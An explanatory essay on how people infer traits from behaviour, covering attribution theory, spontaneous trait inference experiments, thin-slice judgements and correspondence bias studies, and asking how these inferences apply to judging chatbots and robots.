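# Inferring traits from behaviour, in people and in artificial agents

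## What is a trait inference, and what would it mean for it to transfer to a machine?

When people see someone act, they tend to draw conclusions about what that person is like. Psychologists call this trait inference and have studied it since the middle of the twentieth century, mostly in people judging other people. More recently, some researchers have asked whether people do the same when they judge a computer, a virtual character, a robot or a language model.

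A passenger asks a station ticket clerk whether a two-hour delay entitles her to a refund, and he replies, "Check the website." That evening she asks the rail company's chatbot the same question and gets the same three words. She could explain the clerk's reply in several ways. He may be a rude man, or he may have slept badly. His manager may have told staff to keep every exchange under twenty seconds. The queue may have been long, he may not have known the answer, or she may have snapped at him first. Some of these explanations apply to the chatbot with little change. It may have had no access to the refund rules, or her own message may have been abrupt enough to draw an abrupt reply. The company may have instructed it to send all refund questions to the website, or its developers may have built it to be brief. It is harder to say whether "it is rude" is also a possible explanation, and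 what that would mean.

### Traits, situations and two claims that often share a name

A trait, or disposition, is an agent's lasting tendency to act in a certain way across settings. The situation is whatever else shapes the act, such as an order, an incentive or a role. Theories of how ordinary people explain behaviour are called attribution theories. According to *The Correspondence Bias* (Gilbert and Malone, 1995), they all treat causes inside the skin as personal and causes outside it as situational. Gilbert and Malone compare the observer to someone who sees a balloon climb fast on a breezy morning, subtracts the wind's contribution and attributes the rest to helium.

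A cause can lie inside a person and still be temporary, like a headache that is gone by evening. Simply Psychology's *Attribution Theory* summarises the work of the psychologist Bernard Weiner, who separated the question of where a cause lies from the question of whether it lasts. A trait inference depends on whether the cause lasts, so the clerk's bad night belongs with his situation, although it is as much inside him as his character is. This distinction will matter again for the chatbot, which has no skin to mark what is inside it.

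A correspondent inference is the conclusion that an agent has the trait or attitude its behaviour expresses, for example that a man who gives a curt reply is a curt man. It is called correspondence bias when the observer knows that the situation constrained the behaviour but draws the inference anyway. The classic demonstrations used essays whose writers could not choose which side to argue. Similarly, the passenger shows the bias if she has read the twenty-second rule on a notice behind the counter and still goes home thinking the clerk is rude. Calling this a bias does not necessarily mean she has made a mistake, since, as Walker, Smith and Vul (2022) point out, a bias need not reflect illogical thinking.

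The fundamental attribution error is a broader claim than correspondence bias. Lee Ross coined the phrase in 1977 for a general tendency to overrate dispositions and underrate situations as causes of behaviour. Many writers use the two names interchangeably, but evidence for one claim may not support the other. Correspondence bias is a pattern in people's judgements, and Gilbert and Malone count underrating situations as only one of several possible explanations for it.

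In a 1976 experiment by Snyder and Frankel, participants watched a silent film of a woman in an interview. Those who were told beforehand that the topic was sex judged her a more anxious person than those who were told it was politics, even though they had allowed for the effect of the topic. They expected talking about sex to make anyone nervous, so they saw more nervousness in the ambiguous film than was there. After they subtracted the nervousness they thought the topic had caused, some remained, and they attributed it to her character.

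People can also infer too little about someone's character. In Stanley Milgram's obedience experiments, an experimenter ordered participants to give another person electric shocks. Observers typically underestimate how many obeyed, which leads them to unwarranted conclusions about the character of those who did. Gilbert and Malone argue that, by the same reasoning, observers will find nothing remarkable in the minority who refused, and so will miss a trait that probably was there. Observers make this mistake because they underrate the situation, but people can also infer too little by overrating it. In a 1958 study by Strickland, participants gave a watchful supervisor too much of the credit for an employee's honest work, and the employee's own honesty too little.

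It is therefore unclear how often people underrate situations in ordinary life. Laboratory work is badly placed to answer this, because social psychologists pick situations whose power will surprise people, since those are the interesting ones. Krueger, in the encyclopedia entry *Over-Attribution Bias*, adds that the bias reverses when people know someone's disposition and have to judge how strong the situation was. They then attribute even freely chosen behaviour to the situation. Krueger's explanation is that people first attribute an act to whatever they are attending to, and then correct for other causes. If this is right, people favour explanations based on character partly because experimenters keep asking about it.

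### When does an act reveal something about its author?

The theory behind these terms starts with the Austrian psychologist Fritz Heider, who first worked on how people perceive objects. A perceiver receives only light and sound, and infers from them the object they came from, such as a house or a ticking watch. Heider called this inference "attribution". In *The Psychology of Interpersonal Relations* (1958), he extended the idea to how people perceive one another, arguing that they infer something more stable behind a person's behaviour. They use everyday concepts such as *can*, *want* and *intend*, and weigh forces in the person against forces in the environment.

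Later researchers built mainly on that last contrast. Malle and Ickes (2000), in *Fritz Heider*, argue that these researchers took the wrong thing from the book. On their reading, its central distinction is between personal causality, where someone brings about an effect on purpose, and impersonal causality, where nobody intends the effect. This differs from the distinction between person and environment, because sadness at the thought of a dead brother comes from within a person but nobody intends it. Heider's "dispositions" also included wishes, sentiments and above all motives, as well as traits. "He was short with me because he wanted the queue to move" is a good explanation in Heider's terms. It puts the cause inside the clerk without giving him a trait, so it doesn't fit on a scale from "his personality" to "the situation".

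Edward Jones and Keith Davis (1965) also focused on intention, and asked when an observer can infer something about a person from an intended act. According to Simply Psychology's account of their theory, the observer must first believe that the actor was able to do the thing and knew what would come of it. If the clerk had no idea how he sounded, his tone is poor evidence of rudeness. The observer then compares the act with the alternatives the actor passed up, and infers what the actor wanted from the consequences that only the chosen option has, which Jones and Davis called noncommon effects. For example, someone who turns down a well-paid desk job in Leeds for a badly paid job there with a lot of travel presumably wants adventure, but the choice is no evidence that they like Leeds, because both jobs are there.

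Acts that everyone approves of are also weak evidence, because most people would do them whatever they were like. Acts that a role requires are weak evidence too, a point Jones, Davis and Kenneth Gergen had tested in 1961. Participants heard a taped job interview after learning that the job called for either independence, for an astronaut, or conformity, for a submariner. When the candidate seemed wrong for the job, participants judged his real personality with more confidence and agreed with one another more. A candidate who fitted the job might have been showing his character or might just have wanted the job.

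An obvious gap in the theory is that people also infer traits nobody acts on intentionally, such as clumsiness or forgetfulness. Chatbots raise a different problem, because the theory begins with knowledge and intention. The passenger cannot apply it unless she is willing to suppose that the chatbot knew how its reply would come across.

Harold Kelley's theory of 1967 asks for less. It needs no view of what the actor knew or meant, only a record of when the behaviour occurs. People, on this account, attribute an effect to whatever is present when the effect occurs and absent when it does not. Kelley called this covariation and split the evidence into three kinds. Consensus is whether other people act the same way towards the same target. Distinctiveness is whether the actor reserves the behaviour for that target. Consistency is whether the actor does it every time. For the clerk, each becomes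 a yes-or-no question:

| Are other clerks curt with this passenger? (consensus) | Is this clerk curt only with her? (distinctiveness) | Is he curt with her every time? (consistency) | Where the evidence points |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | Yes | The clerk: he is a curt man |
| Yes | Yes | Yes | The passenger: something about her draws it |
| Yes or no | Yes or no | No | The circumstances of that day |

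The table leaves out two combinations. If this clerk is always curt with her but not with other customers, and no other clerk is curt with her, the cause is presumably something between the two of them. If every clerk is curt with her and this one is curt with everybody, both explanations may be true.

McArthur (1972), in *The How and What of Why*, tested the theory with a questionnaire. Participants read about sixteen responses by other people (emotions, accomplishments, opinions and actions), with high or low consensus, distinctiveness and consistency, and said what caused each one. According to Simply Psychology, their answers broadly followed Kelley's rules, though consistency influenced them most and consensus by far the least. So a passenger who hears that every clerk in the building gives the same answer may still think badly of the clerk she met.

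She met him only once, so she has none of this information. For single encounters, Kelley proposed the discounting principle, under which one explanation is trusted less when another plausible one is present. A celebrity who praises a product for a large fee, for example, may or may not like it. Gilbert and Malone treat this principle as an extension of Jones and Davis's rule. In both, an act that the situation demanded is no ground for inferring a trait. Kelley also described the converse, augmenting. If the clerk had been curt while his manager stood beside him listening for politeness, his character would look like a better explanation.

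Discounting assumes that the more the situation explains a behaviour, the less the person does. Krueger doubts that everyday explanation always works this way. People often call someone aggressive after seeing how he responds to an insult. The insult allows the aggression to show, and without it they would hesitate to call him aggressive.

### What counts as a machine's situation?

Artificial agents are machines or programs that act or communicate with people, and research on trait inference has dealt with four kinds. Ordinary computers present questions, answers or advice to a user through text or a voice. Virtual characters are figures on a screen or in virtual reality. Researchers call a virtual character an avatar when it is controlled by a person, who has traits and a situation of their own. Robots act through a physical body. Language models produce text in reply to text, and most people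 use them as chatbots.

To apply the theories above to any of these, an observer needs to know what counts as the situation and what counts as the disposition. The user's request is easy to classify as part of the situation, because it comes from outside the machine and changes from one exchange to the next. If the passenger's abrupt message drew the abrupt reply, the message is a situational cause on any definition.

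Standing instructions are a harder case. The company's order to send refund questions to the website looks just like the manager's order to the clerk. But Gilbert and Malone point out that constraints on people come in different sorts. A hard quiz question limits what a contestant can do, whatever she thinks or wants, while a debate coach's order gives the debater a reason to obey but leaves her free to disobey. The debater has her own views, which may conflict with the order, so it makes sense to ask what she "really" believes. It is unclear whether a chatbot has anything like those views for its instructions to conflict with. The passenger also only ever meets this chatbot with its instructions in place. It is curt every time, on every subject, so if she asks Kelley's questions, she will conclude that it is a curt chatbot, even though the same model might be chatty with another company's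 instructions.

*Does the Correspondence Bias Apply to Social Robots?* (2022), which reports an experiment on people's judgements of a robot and a human giving speeches, describes a robot's behaviour as wholly determined by its programming, its design and the people who run it. This makes the program part of the robot's situation. But the article also suggests that observers may treat the program as the robot's disposition, reasoning that if its programming makes it act this way, then this is what the robot is like.

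A program looks like an outside force because somebody else wrote it for their own purposes and can rewrite it tomorrow. But people do not choose their genes or upbringing, and attribution theories still count the lasting effects of both as part of the person. If a trait is a lasting tendency, its origin does not matter, and a program that gives short answers to everyone in every setting has such a tendency. Counting the program as part of the machine therefore seems the better reading, but it makes correspondence bias harder to apply. That bias concerns the gap between what an agent is disposed to do and what its circumstances make it do, and the more of a machine's behaviour comes from the inside, the less room there is for such a gap. For a robot that recites a script, there may be no gap at all. The 2022 article makes this point when it questions whether a programmed machine could hold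 an attitude at odds with its actions.

### Three senses of transfer

The claim that trait inference "transfers" to machines can mean that people judge machines and other people similarly. For example, the passenger rates the clerk and the chatbot equally rude, and learning about the company's rules softens both ratings by the same amount. Testing this requires two groups of observers who see the same behaviour, one from a person and the other from a machine. Much of the research has used a simpler method. According to *Does the Correspondence Bias Apply to Social Robots?*, researchers usually pick a finding about people, put a machine in the person's place and see whether the finding recurs. Without a human group for comparison, they can show that an effect has the same direction for machines but not whether it is as large.

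The claim can also mean that people reason in the same way about both. The passenger may think the clerk chose to be short with her, but think of the chatbot's manner much as she thinks of a stiff door. She could then rate both six out of seven for rudeness despite reasoning differently about each. The 2022 article raises a possibility of this kind, that observers may understand a human attitude as something a person holds and could conceal, but a robot's attitude as only the behaviour they see.

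Finally, the claim can mean that people judge machines as accurately as they judge one another. Accuracy depends on the agent as well as the observer. If the clerk is curt with everyone for years, but the chatbot's manner changes with the next update, the same reasoning gives the passenger a sound judgement of the clerk and a poor one of the chatbot. Conversely, someone with mistaken ideas about what goes on inside a chatbot might still predict its replies well. To measure accuracy, researchers must check the judgement against something else, such as how the agent treats a different customer the following week. Experiments with assigned speeches usually lack such a check, because nobody has established what the speaker really thinks.

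## How do people get from a brief observation to a trait?

Nobody asked the passenger what she thought of the ticket clerk, but in most attribution experiments participants read about or watch a person and are then asked to rate how anxious, independent or sincere that person is. The question may create the judgement, because people asked to rate a stranger's anxiety will give a number even if they hadn't thought about it before. To find out what people infer without being asked, psychologists look for traces of the inference, usually in memory. A spontaneous trait inference is one that someone makes without being asked to and without intending to judge.

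### Catching an inference that nobody asked for

Laraine Winter and James Uleman published the first experiments of this kind in 1984, in *When Are Social Judgments Made?* Participants read sentences for what they thought was a memory test. One sentence was "The librarian carries the old woman's groceries across the street", which implies that the librarian is helpful without using the word. Later they wrote down the sentences they remembered. For some sentences the hint was the implied trait ("helpful"), for others it was a word closely linked to something in the sentence ("books", for the librarian), and for the rest there was no hint.

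Winter and Uleman relied on an earlier finding that a hint aids recall most when the person stored it along with the thing to be remembered. If readers thought "helpful" while reading about the librarian, that word should later help them recall the sentence. Participants did recall the sentences best when given trait words, and they were not aware of having inferred any traits.

But the hint could also help people recall a sentence even if they inferred no trait while reading it. Someone who sees "helpful" can think of things helpful people do, such as carrying groceries, and remember the sentence that way without ever having thought about the librarian's character. Bassili and Smith (1986), in *On the Spontaneity of Trait Attribution*, argued that the reader's strategy matters. Ten years later, D'Agostino and Beegle (1996), in *A Reevaluation of the Evidence for Spontaneous Trait Inferences*,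 found a more serious problem with the usual design, in which each participant has hints for some sentences and none for others. Recalling the hinted sentences can interfere with recalling the others, which makes the hints look more useful than they are. When D'Agostino and Beegle gave one group hints and another group none, the advantage disappeared, and with only a minute for recall, the group with hints did worse. They concluded that readers do not infer traits spontaneously.

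By then other researchers were developing tasks that avoid this problem. The most widely used is the false-recognition task from Todorov and Uleman's *Spontaneous trait inferences are bound to actors' faces* (2002). *Spontaneous State Inferences* (Kruse, 2022) explains it with a man called Marvin. Participants see Marvin's photograph with the sentence "Marvin laughed about the joke", which implies that he is jolly. They try to memorise this pair and a few dozen others. Afterwards they see Marvin's face again with the word "jolly", and have to say whether that word was in his sentence. It was not, but a participant who thought "jolly" while reading may mistake her own thought for something she read.

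A participant might also say yes because "jolly" feels familiar. So on other trials, the researchers show a face with a trait implied by a sentence about someone else. If participants wrongly say yes more often when the trait fits the sentence about that person, the researchers conclude that participants inferred the trait and attached it to that person. Participants have no reason to do this on purpose, because it makes them worse at the task.

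Todorov and Uleman found the effect in six experiments, even when participants saw 120 behaviours for five seconds each. Participants probably didn't often work out the trait at the test by remembering what Marvin did and noticing that "jolly" suits it. Kruse reports that they could recall only about 12% of the behaviours when they saw just the faces, and that the errors occurred even for behaviours they could neither recall nor recognise. Kruse accepts that remembering the behaviour may still explain some of the errors. The effect also seems to depend on what Marvin did, and not on individual words such as "joke" calling up "jolly". It disappeared when researchers rearranged the sentences so that Marvin read a joke about someone laughing.

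False recognition has its own weakness, which is that a participant with a very good memory may infer that Marvin is jolly and still answer correctly because she remembers exactly what the sentence said. Savings in relearning, a task Donal Carlston and John Skowronski introduced in 1994, avoids this problem. It relies on the old observation that people learn something faster the second time, even if they think they have forgotten it. Participants first see faces with behaviours, for example a woman who lost track of a two-year-old while babysitting. Then they see the same faces with single trait words and try to learn the pairs. Finally they see each face alone and try to recall the word. If they learn "irresponsible" more easily for the babysitter than a word her behaviour did not imply, they had presumably partly learned it already. Carlston and Skowronski still found this advantage after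 a week, and for behaviours that participants no longer recognised.

Hupbach and Olcaysoy Okten (2026), in *When does the forgetting of trait-implying behaviors affect subsequent person impressions?*, used the task to test whether people can get rid of such an inference. Their 119 participants saw 24 faces, each paired with a behaviour, and were told after each one to remember or forget the behaviour. For each face, they then learned a trait word that either matched or contradicted the behaviour. They recalled more of the matching words, and the instruction to forget made no detectable difference to this advantage. In a second experiment with 49 people, the same instruction did impair memory for the behaviours themselves. People may therefore forget a behaviour and still associate the person's face with the trait they inferred from it.

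### How large is the effect?

In *Spontaneous Trait Inferences From Behavior*, Bott, Brockmann and colleagues (2022) combined results from 86 publications, covering 13,630 participants. They left cued recall, Winter and Uleman's method, out of the main analysis because it has been criticised and its effect sizes are not comparable with the others. They report making this decision only after reviewers had seen an earlier version. The average effect was dz = 0.59 (95% confidence interval 0.53 to 0.66).

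Researchers use dz when the same people go through both conditions. For each participant they take the difference between the two, for example how much more often she wrongly recognises implied traits than control traits. Then they divide the average difference by its spread:

dz = mean of the differences ÷ standard deviation of the differences

If participants made 12 percentage points more errors on implied traits, and the standard deviation of that gap was 20 points, dz would be 0.6. From their average effect, which is large by the standards of social psychology, Bott and colleagues expect about 72% of participants to show a difference in the predicted direction. A gap of 3 points with a standard deviation of 5 would also give a dz of 0.6, because dz measures how consistently a difference appears from one person to the next. It does not measure the strength of the impression, such as how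 rude the passenger thinks the clerk is.

The effect also varies a lot around the average. Bott and colleagues estimated how much the true effects differ between publications (a standard deviation of 0.23), between studies in the same publication (0.13) and between measurements on the same sample (0.25). Adding the variances gives an overall standard deviation of about 0.36, so the true effect in a new comparison could plausibly be from about zero to about 1.3.

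Part of this variation comes from the task. Tasks that test people after they have learned about many actors, such as false recognition and relearning, averaged 0.69, while tasks that test each sentence immediately averaged 0.38. In the most common immediate test, participants read a sentence like "John gets an A for the test" and then decide whether a word such as "smart" was in it. They take longer to reject "smart" than an unrelated trait like "helpful". This suggests that smartness came to mind while they were reading, though not necessarily that they attached it to John.

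The effect is larger after a delay. If the inferences were associations that faded within seconds, it should have been smaller. Bott and colleagues suggest that remembering may add to the effect, or that the immediate tests are so easy that participants make few errors of any kind. Neither suggestion has much support yet, because longer delays and distracting tasks in between, which should make the tests harder, did not significantly change the effect.

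Journals prefer striking results, so a meta-analysis can overestimate an effect if studies with disappointing results go unpublished. Bott and colleagues checked for this bias and found almost the same average effect in unpublished studies (0.59) as in published ones (0.60). Small studies, which usually get published only if their effects are large, did not report reliably larger effects than big ones, and the main results held after statistical corrections for such a pattern. However, older studies and those in more prestigious journals found somewhat larger effects, which may be a sign of bias.

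Many psychologists had expected weaker inferences in East Asia because they thought people there pay more attention to the situation. Inferences were weaker in samples from China and Japan (0.51) than in European and North American ones (0.62), but the difference was not statistically significant. Stereotypes also seem to matter less than earlier work had suggested. In that work, people were less inclined to infer "smart" when a garbage man won the science quiz than when a professor did. Mangels and Degner (2023), in *When the punk wishes you a great day, he still appears friendly*, tried to reproduce the pattern with 1,004 participants and a much larger set of sentences. Participants inferred traits in all four experiments, but stereotypes affected those inferences in only one, and only slightly.

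I think a more important limitation is that participants in nearly all of this research read sentences about behaviour instead of observing it. Researchers choose these sentences because people agree on the trait they imply. Readers may also assume that a writer who mentions someone stepping on a dance partner's toes does so for a reason. Bott and colleagues raise this point themselves, and say it is unknown whether people draw the same inferences from behaviour they see.

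### A rude man or a man in a bad mood?

Almost all of these experiments tested only trait words, so they could not detect other kinds of inference. Kruse gives the example of someone who yawns and says he is going to bed. Most people would conclude that he is tired rather than lazy. Tiredness is a passing state, like the clerk's bad night.

Kruse and Degner (2021), in *Spontaneous state inferences*, used the same memory tasks to test whether people also infer states. Kruse's later account of the work describes four preregistered experiments, three with false recognition and one with an immediate test. The sentences implied a trait, a state, or both. Participants made the telltale errors for states as well as for traits, and sentences that implied both produced both kinds of inference. In a fifth experiment, participants treated states and traits as different guides to what a person would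 do, so the two were not just different words for the same thing.

This weakens a popular explanation of correspondence bias, that people quickly infer a trait first and have to correct for the situation afterwards. The passenger may have thought "rude" and "stressed" at the same moment. If so, we still need to explain why "rude" was the impression that lasted.

Someone who spontaneously infers that a person is rude may not expect him to be rude next time. Hupbach and Olcaysoy Okten asked a third group how likely each person was to behave in ways that fitted or contradicted the earlier behaviour. Participants had weaker expectations of similar behaviour from people whose behaviour they had been told to forget, although the same instruction had not weakened the link between face and trait in the relearning task. Apparently, a trait word can stay linked to a face while people become less confident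 that the person will behave that way again. If a trait is a lasting tendency, expecting similar behaviour is better evidence that someone has inferred a trait than linking the word to the face.

Spontaneous trait inferences can be quick, but they still take mental effort. In *The efficiency of binding spontaneous trait inferences to actors' faces*, Todorov and Uleman found the false-recognition effect even when participants saw each face and behaviour for only two seconds. But Kruse found that keeping other material in mind reduced inferences about both states and traits. When the sentences implied both, a heavy memory load eliminated the effects. Real behaviour is usually at least as ambiguous as those sentences, so people may infer traits less readily in a busy station than they do from simple sentences.

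### Is it attribution or just association?

In experiments, people tend to see a person who describes someone else's trait as having that trait too. Psychologists call this spontaneous trait transference. For example, if a friend tells you that his neighbour kicks puppies, the friend tends to seem a little cruel himself, even though you have learned nothing bad about him.

This makes no sense as a conclusion about the friend's character. The simplest explanation is that "cruel" came to mind while you were looking at him, and the two became linked in memory, much as a song becomes linked with the place where you first heard it. The same kind of link might also explain all the experiments above. Perhaps Marvin seems jolly only because people linked the word with him in memory, without drawing any conclusion about him.

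Showing participants two faces at once can test whether they link a trait to the person who acted or just to any face they see with the behaviour. In *The person reference process in spontaneous trait inferences*, Todorov and Uleman showed two faces with a sentence about one of them. Participants later made more false recognitions when the trait was paired with the actor's face than with the other face, even a week later. Merely seeing a face and a trait-implying sentence together would not produce that difference. In *Two faces are better than one*, Goren and Todorov found that transference, in which the trait becomes associated with someone other than the actor, was weaker than inference, but occurred even when participants were clearly told that the face had nothing to do with the behaviour. Separating the faces from the behaviours on the screen eliminated transference but did not eliminate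 inferences about the actor.

The same process could produce both the weaker effect and the stronger one. People pay more attention to the person who kicks the puppy than to the person who reports it, and that extra attention alone could produce a stronger link. Orghian, Garcia-Marques and colleagues (2015) defend a view of this kind in *A Connectionist Model of Spontaneous Trait Inference and Spontaneous Trait Transference*, using a computer model to argue that two separate processes are not needed to explain the findings.

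The result that fits this view least well comes from *Interfering with inferential, but not associative, processes underlying spontaneous trait inference*. Participants read descriptions that people gave of themselves or of somebody else, and some had to decide whether each speaker was lying, which gave them something other than a trait to infer. This task reduced the relearning advantage for speakers who described themselves, but not for those who described others. If both effects reflected the same kind of link, the task should have weakened both. A third study found no support for the idea that the task had merely kept participants too busy.

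I think this favours the view that people make some real inferences about actors as well as associations, but the question is not settled. *Re-examining Spontaneous Trait Transference from an Attributional Perspective* (2025) tests which conditions transference depends on. If they turn out to be the conditions that matter for attribution, transference would no longer be a clean example of association without attribution, and the comparison with Marvin would be much weaker.

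### Half a minute of a teacher, a tenth of a second of a face

The memory tasks can show that people made an inference, but not whether it was correct, because the people described, such as Marvin, are fictional. Research on thin slices uses real people. A thin slice is a sample of someone's behaviour lasting from seconds to a few minutes. Researchers compare judgements of the sample with other information about the person.

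Nalini Ambady and Robert Rosenthal gave the best-known demonstration in *Half a Minute* (1993). They filmed 13 graduate students teaching university classes and cut three ten-second clips of each, from the beginning, middle and end of a class. Nine undergraduates who did not know the teachers watched the clips without sound and rated qualities such as warmth, confidence and enthusiasm. Ambady and Rosenthal averaged the ratings and compared them with end-of-semester evaluations from the teachers' own students. The correlation was 0.76, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. They also tested high-school teachers, using the principal's ratings instead of student evaluations, and found a correlation of 0.68. Clips totalling fifteen or even six seconds per teacher predicted the evaluations about as well.

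These numbers are remarkable, but they come from only 13 teachers. With a sample that small, a correlation of 0.76 has a 95% confidence interval of about 0.36 to 0.92. Averaging the raters' judgments also helps, because their individual quirks cancel out, so a single passenger looking at a single clerk should expect to do worse. The students' evaluations were also impressions. If warm, lively teachers get good evaluations regardless of how much their students learn, the raters predicted the teachers' popularity rather than their skill.

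Ambady and Rosenthal's earlier meta-analysis, *Thin Slices of Expressive Behavior as Predictors of Interpersonal Consequences* (1992), gives a better estimate of the overall effect size. It covered 38 results from clinical and social psychology, including the detection of lies, all based on less than five minutes of behaviour. The average correlation between prediction and outcome was 0.39, so the judgements accounted for about 15% of the variance in outcomes. Predictions based on less than half a minute of behaviour were no less accurate than those based on four or five minutes. But predicting an outcome is easier than identifying a trait. An observer can tell that someone is nervous in an interview, and even that it will go badly, without knowing whether he is a nervous man, which depends on how he behaves elsewhere.

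Janine Willis and Alexander Todorov tested much shorter observations, using photographs instead of behaviour. In *First Impressions* (2006), they showed participants unfamiliar faces for a tenth of a second, half a second or a full second, and asked them to judge how attractive, likeable, trustworthy, competent or aggressive each person was. Judgements made after a tenth of a second correlated highly with those of other people who had looked for as long as they wanted, and more time did not significantly increase the correlation. Increasing the time from a tenth to half a second did make participants more confident and their judgements more negative.

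Willis and Todorov found that people form first impressions of faces quickly, and that people who glance at a face largely agree with people who study it. People often cite this as evidence that first impressions are accurate, but Willis and Todorov did not check whether the people who looked trustworthy could be trusted. People who shared a stereotype would agree just as quickly as people who could recognise trustworthiness.

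In *Accuracy in Facial Trustworthiness Impressions*, Foo, Sutherland and colleagues used one meta-analysis to test whether the faces people trust more belong to more trustworthy people, and another to test whether individual perceivers can tell who is trustworthy better than chance. In both, accuracy was above chance but modest. Faces may therefore carry some information about trustworthiness, but too little to judge a particular stranger with much confidence.

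Traits are hard to infer from a photograph partly because it shows only one moment. Princeton Alumni Weekly's *Psychology* describes a study in which Todorov showed participants several photographs of the same person with different expressions. A slight change in expression was enough to make the person look extroverted in one picture and introverted in another. Participants still described what they saw with stable traits like "extroverted", even though a passing emotion like "happy" would have been enough.

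## How far do people ignore the situation when they judge a person?

People who judge character from a photograph see little of the situation, so they can make almost no allowance for it. In the classic experiments on correspondence bias, researchers explicitly told participants about the situation and measured how much this changed their judgements.

### The Castro essays

Jones and Harris (1967), in *The Attribution of Attitudes*, gave 51 students at Duke University a short essay about Fidel Castro's Cuba and asked them to work out what its writer really thought. The essay was supposedly another student's answer in a political science exam. It either defended or criticised Castro, and was about 200 words long and of C+ quality, with spelling mistakes and crossings-out. Participants could see from the exam question at the top how much choice the writer had. In one version, the writer could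 choose whether to defend or criticise Castro. In the others, the writer had been assigned the side the essay took.

Participants predicted how far the writer would agree with ten statements about Cuba. Their predictions added up to a score between 10, for someone strongly against Castro, and 70, for someone strongly in favour. The average scores were:

| | Essay for Castro | Essay against Castro | Gap |
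|---|---|---|---|
| The writer chose the side | 59.62 | 17.38 | 42.24 |
| The instructor chose the side | 44.10 | 22.87 | 21.23 |

Participants rated the two assigned writers 21 points apart, compared with 42 points for the writers who chose their position, so taking away the writer's choice halved the gap. If participants had fully discounted the assigned essays, they would have given both assigned writers about the same score, presumably close to what they expected of any student. They therefore took the situation into account a good deal, though less than the theory of the time required, whereas textbook summaries often say that people ignore it.

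Participants also disagreed widely about the writer assigned to defend Castro, whose average score was 44. The standard deviation of that writer's scores was about 12 points, compared with 3 or 4 for each of the other three writers. Few American students in the 1960s supported Castro, so an essay in his favour was surprising unless the exam question required it. Some participants apparently judged the writer by the essay, and others almost entirely by the question.

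Jones and Harris worried that some participants had not noticed the exam question, or had not believed it. In a second experiment, with 97 students, they presented the essay as a draft for a debate and said aloud whether the team's adviser had picked the side. Participants understood this well, and those who read an assigned defence of Castro rated the debater's freedom at about 2 on a scale where 7 meant complete freedom. Yet assigning the side reduced the gap between the two essays only from 35 points to 18, again about half. Some participants first had to write an assigned essay themselves, so that they would know how it felt, but this made no systematic difference.

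Other participants in the second experiment read a balanced essay by a debater whose adviser had ordered him to take one side. A debater who writes a balanced essay when ordered to attack Castro presumably has some sympathy for him. Participants gave this debater a score of about 40, roughly the same as one who had defended Castro as ordered. They gave 33 to a debater who wrote a balanced essay when ordered to defend Castro, and only 24 to one who attacked him as ordered, even though only the first had shown any reluctance to support Castro. The orders affected the judgements, but the content of the essay affected them more.

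A third experiment replaced Cuba with racial segregation and the essays with tape-recorded speeches. This time the speaker received a list of ready-made arguments, so participants had less reason to think he had come up with them himself. The gap for assigned speeches was 57% of the gap for chosen ones when the speaker was a Northerner, and 49% when he was a Southerner.

Even a speaker who was told which side to take could choose his arguments and how to put them. Jones and Harris thought this freedom mattered, and expected people not to infer the speaker's views if he merely read out a finished speech. The participants' inference may also be defensible, since the way a person carries out an order may be real evidence of what he thinks.

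### Who looks clever in a quiz?

For a decade, most follow-up research stayed with essays and attitudes. Lee Ross, Teresa Amabile and Julia Steinmetz (1977) showed that a role can also distort judgements of ability. In Gilbert and Malone's account, the experimenters randomly assigned participants to be quizmasters or contestants in a mock game show. The quizmasters wrote the questions, drawing on whatever obscure things they happened to know. Contestants got many of them wrong, and observers concluded that the quizmasters were brighter.

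The quizmaster wrote the questions, so he never had to reveal what he did not know, but the contestant could be asked about things she did not know. If they had drawn the opposite roles, she could have asked about her own hobbies and he would have looked ignorant.

The contestant, unlike the debater, could not defy her situation, so her failure is weaker evidence about her than his essay is about him. Observers still drew a conclusion about her from that failure.

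### Judging first and correcting later

People who know that a writer had no choice about what to write still give weight to it when they judge him. Gilbert, Pelham and Krull (1988), in *On Cognitive Busyness*, explained this by dividing the judgement into three steps. An observer categorises the act (she is fidgeting), then infers the trait it implies (she is an anxious person), and finally corrects for the situation (but anyone would fidget if they had to talk about that). Correction takes more effort than the first two steps, so it should be the first to suffer when the observer has something else to think about.

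Gilbert and colleagues showed participants a silent video of a woman who looked nervous while talking to a stranger. Subtitles gave the topics she had to discuss, which were either embarrassing, such as her sexual fantasies, or harmless, such as her hobbies. Participants who only watched took the topics into account, and rated her a less anxious person when the topics were embarrassing. Participants who had to memorise words at the same time rated her as anxious whatever she was discussing.

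The researchers ruled out the possibility that the second group was too busy to read the subtitles by making the topics themselves the words to memorise. These participants were rehearsing "sexual fantasies", the topic that excused the woman's behaviour, yet they still made no allowance for it when they judged her.

The second experiment used an assigned speech, much as Jones and Harris had. According to *Gilbert, Pelham, & Krull (1988)*, Carleton College's summary of the method, 63 students at the University of Texas heard a speech for or against abortion that another student had supposedly put together from two newspaper editorials. The experimenter stressed that the speaker's side had been assigned by chance and that his real opinion would be hard to detect. Participants took the assignment into account only when they were not mentally busy.

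Outside the laboratory, most observers are busy. The passenger at the ticket counter is working out how to get home, deciding what to say next and trying not to lose her temper. She may have read the notice about the twenty-second rule, and may even remember it later, but not have taken it into account when she judged the clerk.

Whether observers judge the person or the situation first depends on what they want to know. Gilbert and Malone describe a 1993 study in which Krull asked participants to judge the situation instead of the woman. Participants first decided that the topic must be very upsetting, then corrected for the possibility that she was a nervous person. Mental load disrupted that correction too, so busy participants overestimated the situation's influence. This fits Krueger's observation that people seem to favour character partly because experimenters keep asking about it.

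Kruse found that a heavy memory load also weakens spontaneous trait inferences, so inferring a trait and correcting for the situation differ only in how much effort they take. Mental load cannot fully explain the Castro results, because those participants still showed the gap without a second task.

### Four causes of one bias

Gilbert and Malone argue that psychologists failed to agree on the cause of correspondence bias because it has several causes. One is insufficient correction, as with the woman discussing her fantasies. Observers can also make mistakes at each earlier step in the judgement.

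An observer may not know about the situation. People rarely see the audience pressure, parent's threat or rule in a staff manual that affects the behaviour they are watching. Gilbert and Malone explain the quiz experiment this way, arguing that observers did not grasp how much the contestant's role constrained her. It can also be hard to know how the person being judged sees the situation. A senator who defends abortion rights to a women's organisation may only be pleasing her audience. But if she believes she is addressing a convention of Catholic priests, the same speech is strong evidence of what she thinks.

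An observer who knows about the situation may still misjudge its power. When experimenters ask people to write an essay against their own views, nearly everyone agrees. Yet when Sherman (1980) asked students whether they would do it, almost three quarters predicted that they would refuse. Someone who believes she would refuse will naturally suspect that a person who wrote the essay didn't much mind its message. This is a problem for Jones and Harris, who thought it fair to assume that their participants would have argued for a false opinion if an authority told them to. They were probably right about that, but the participants may not have known how readily they would comply.

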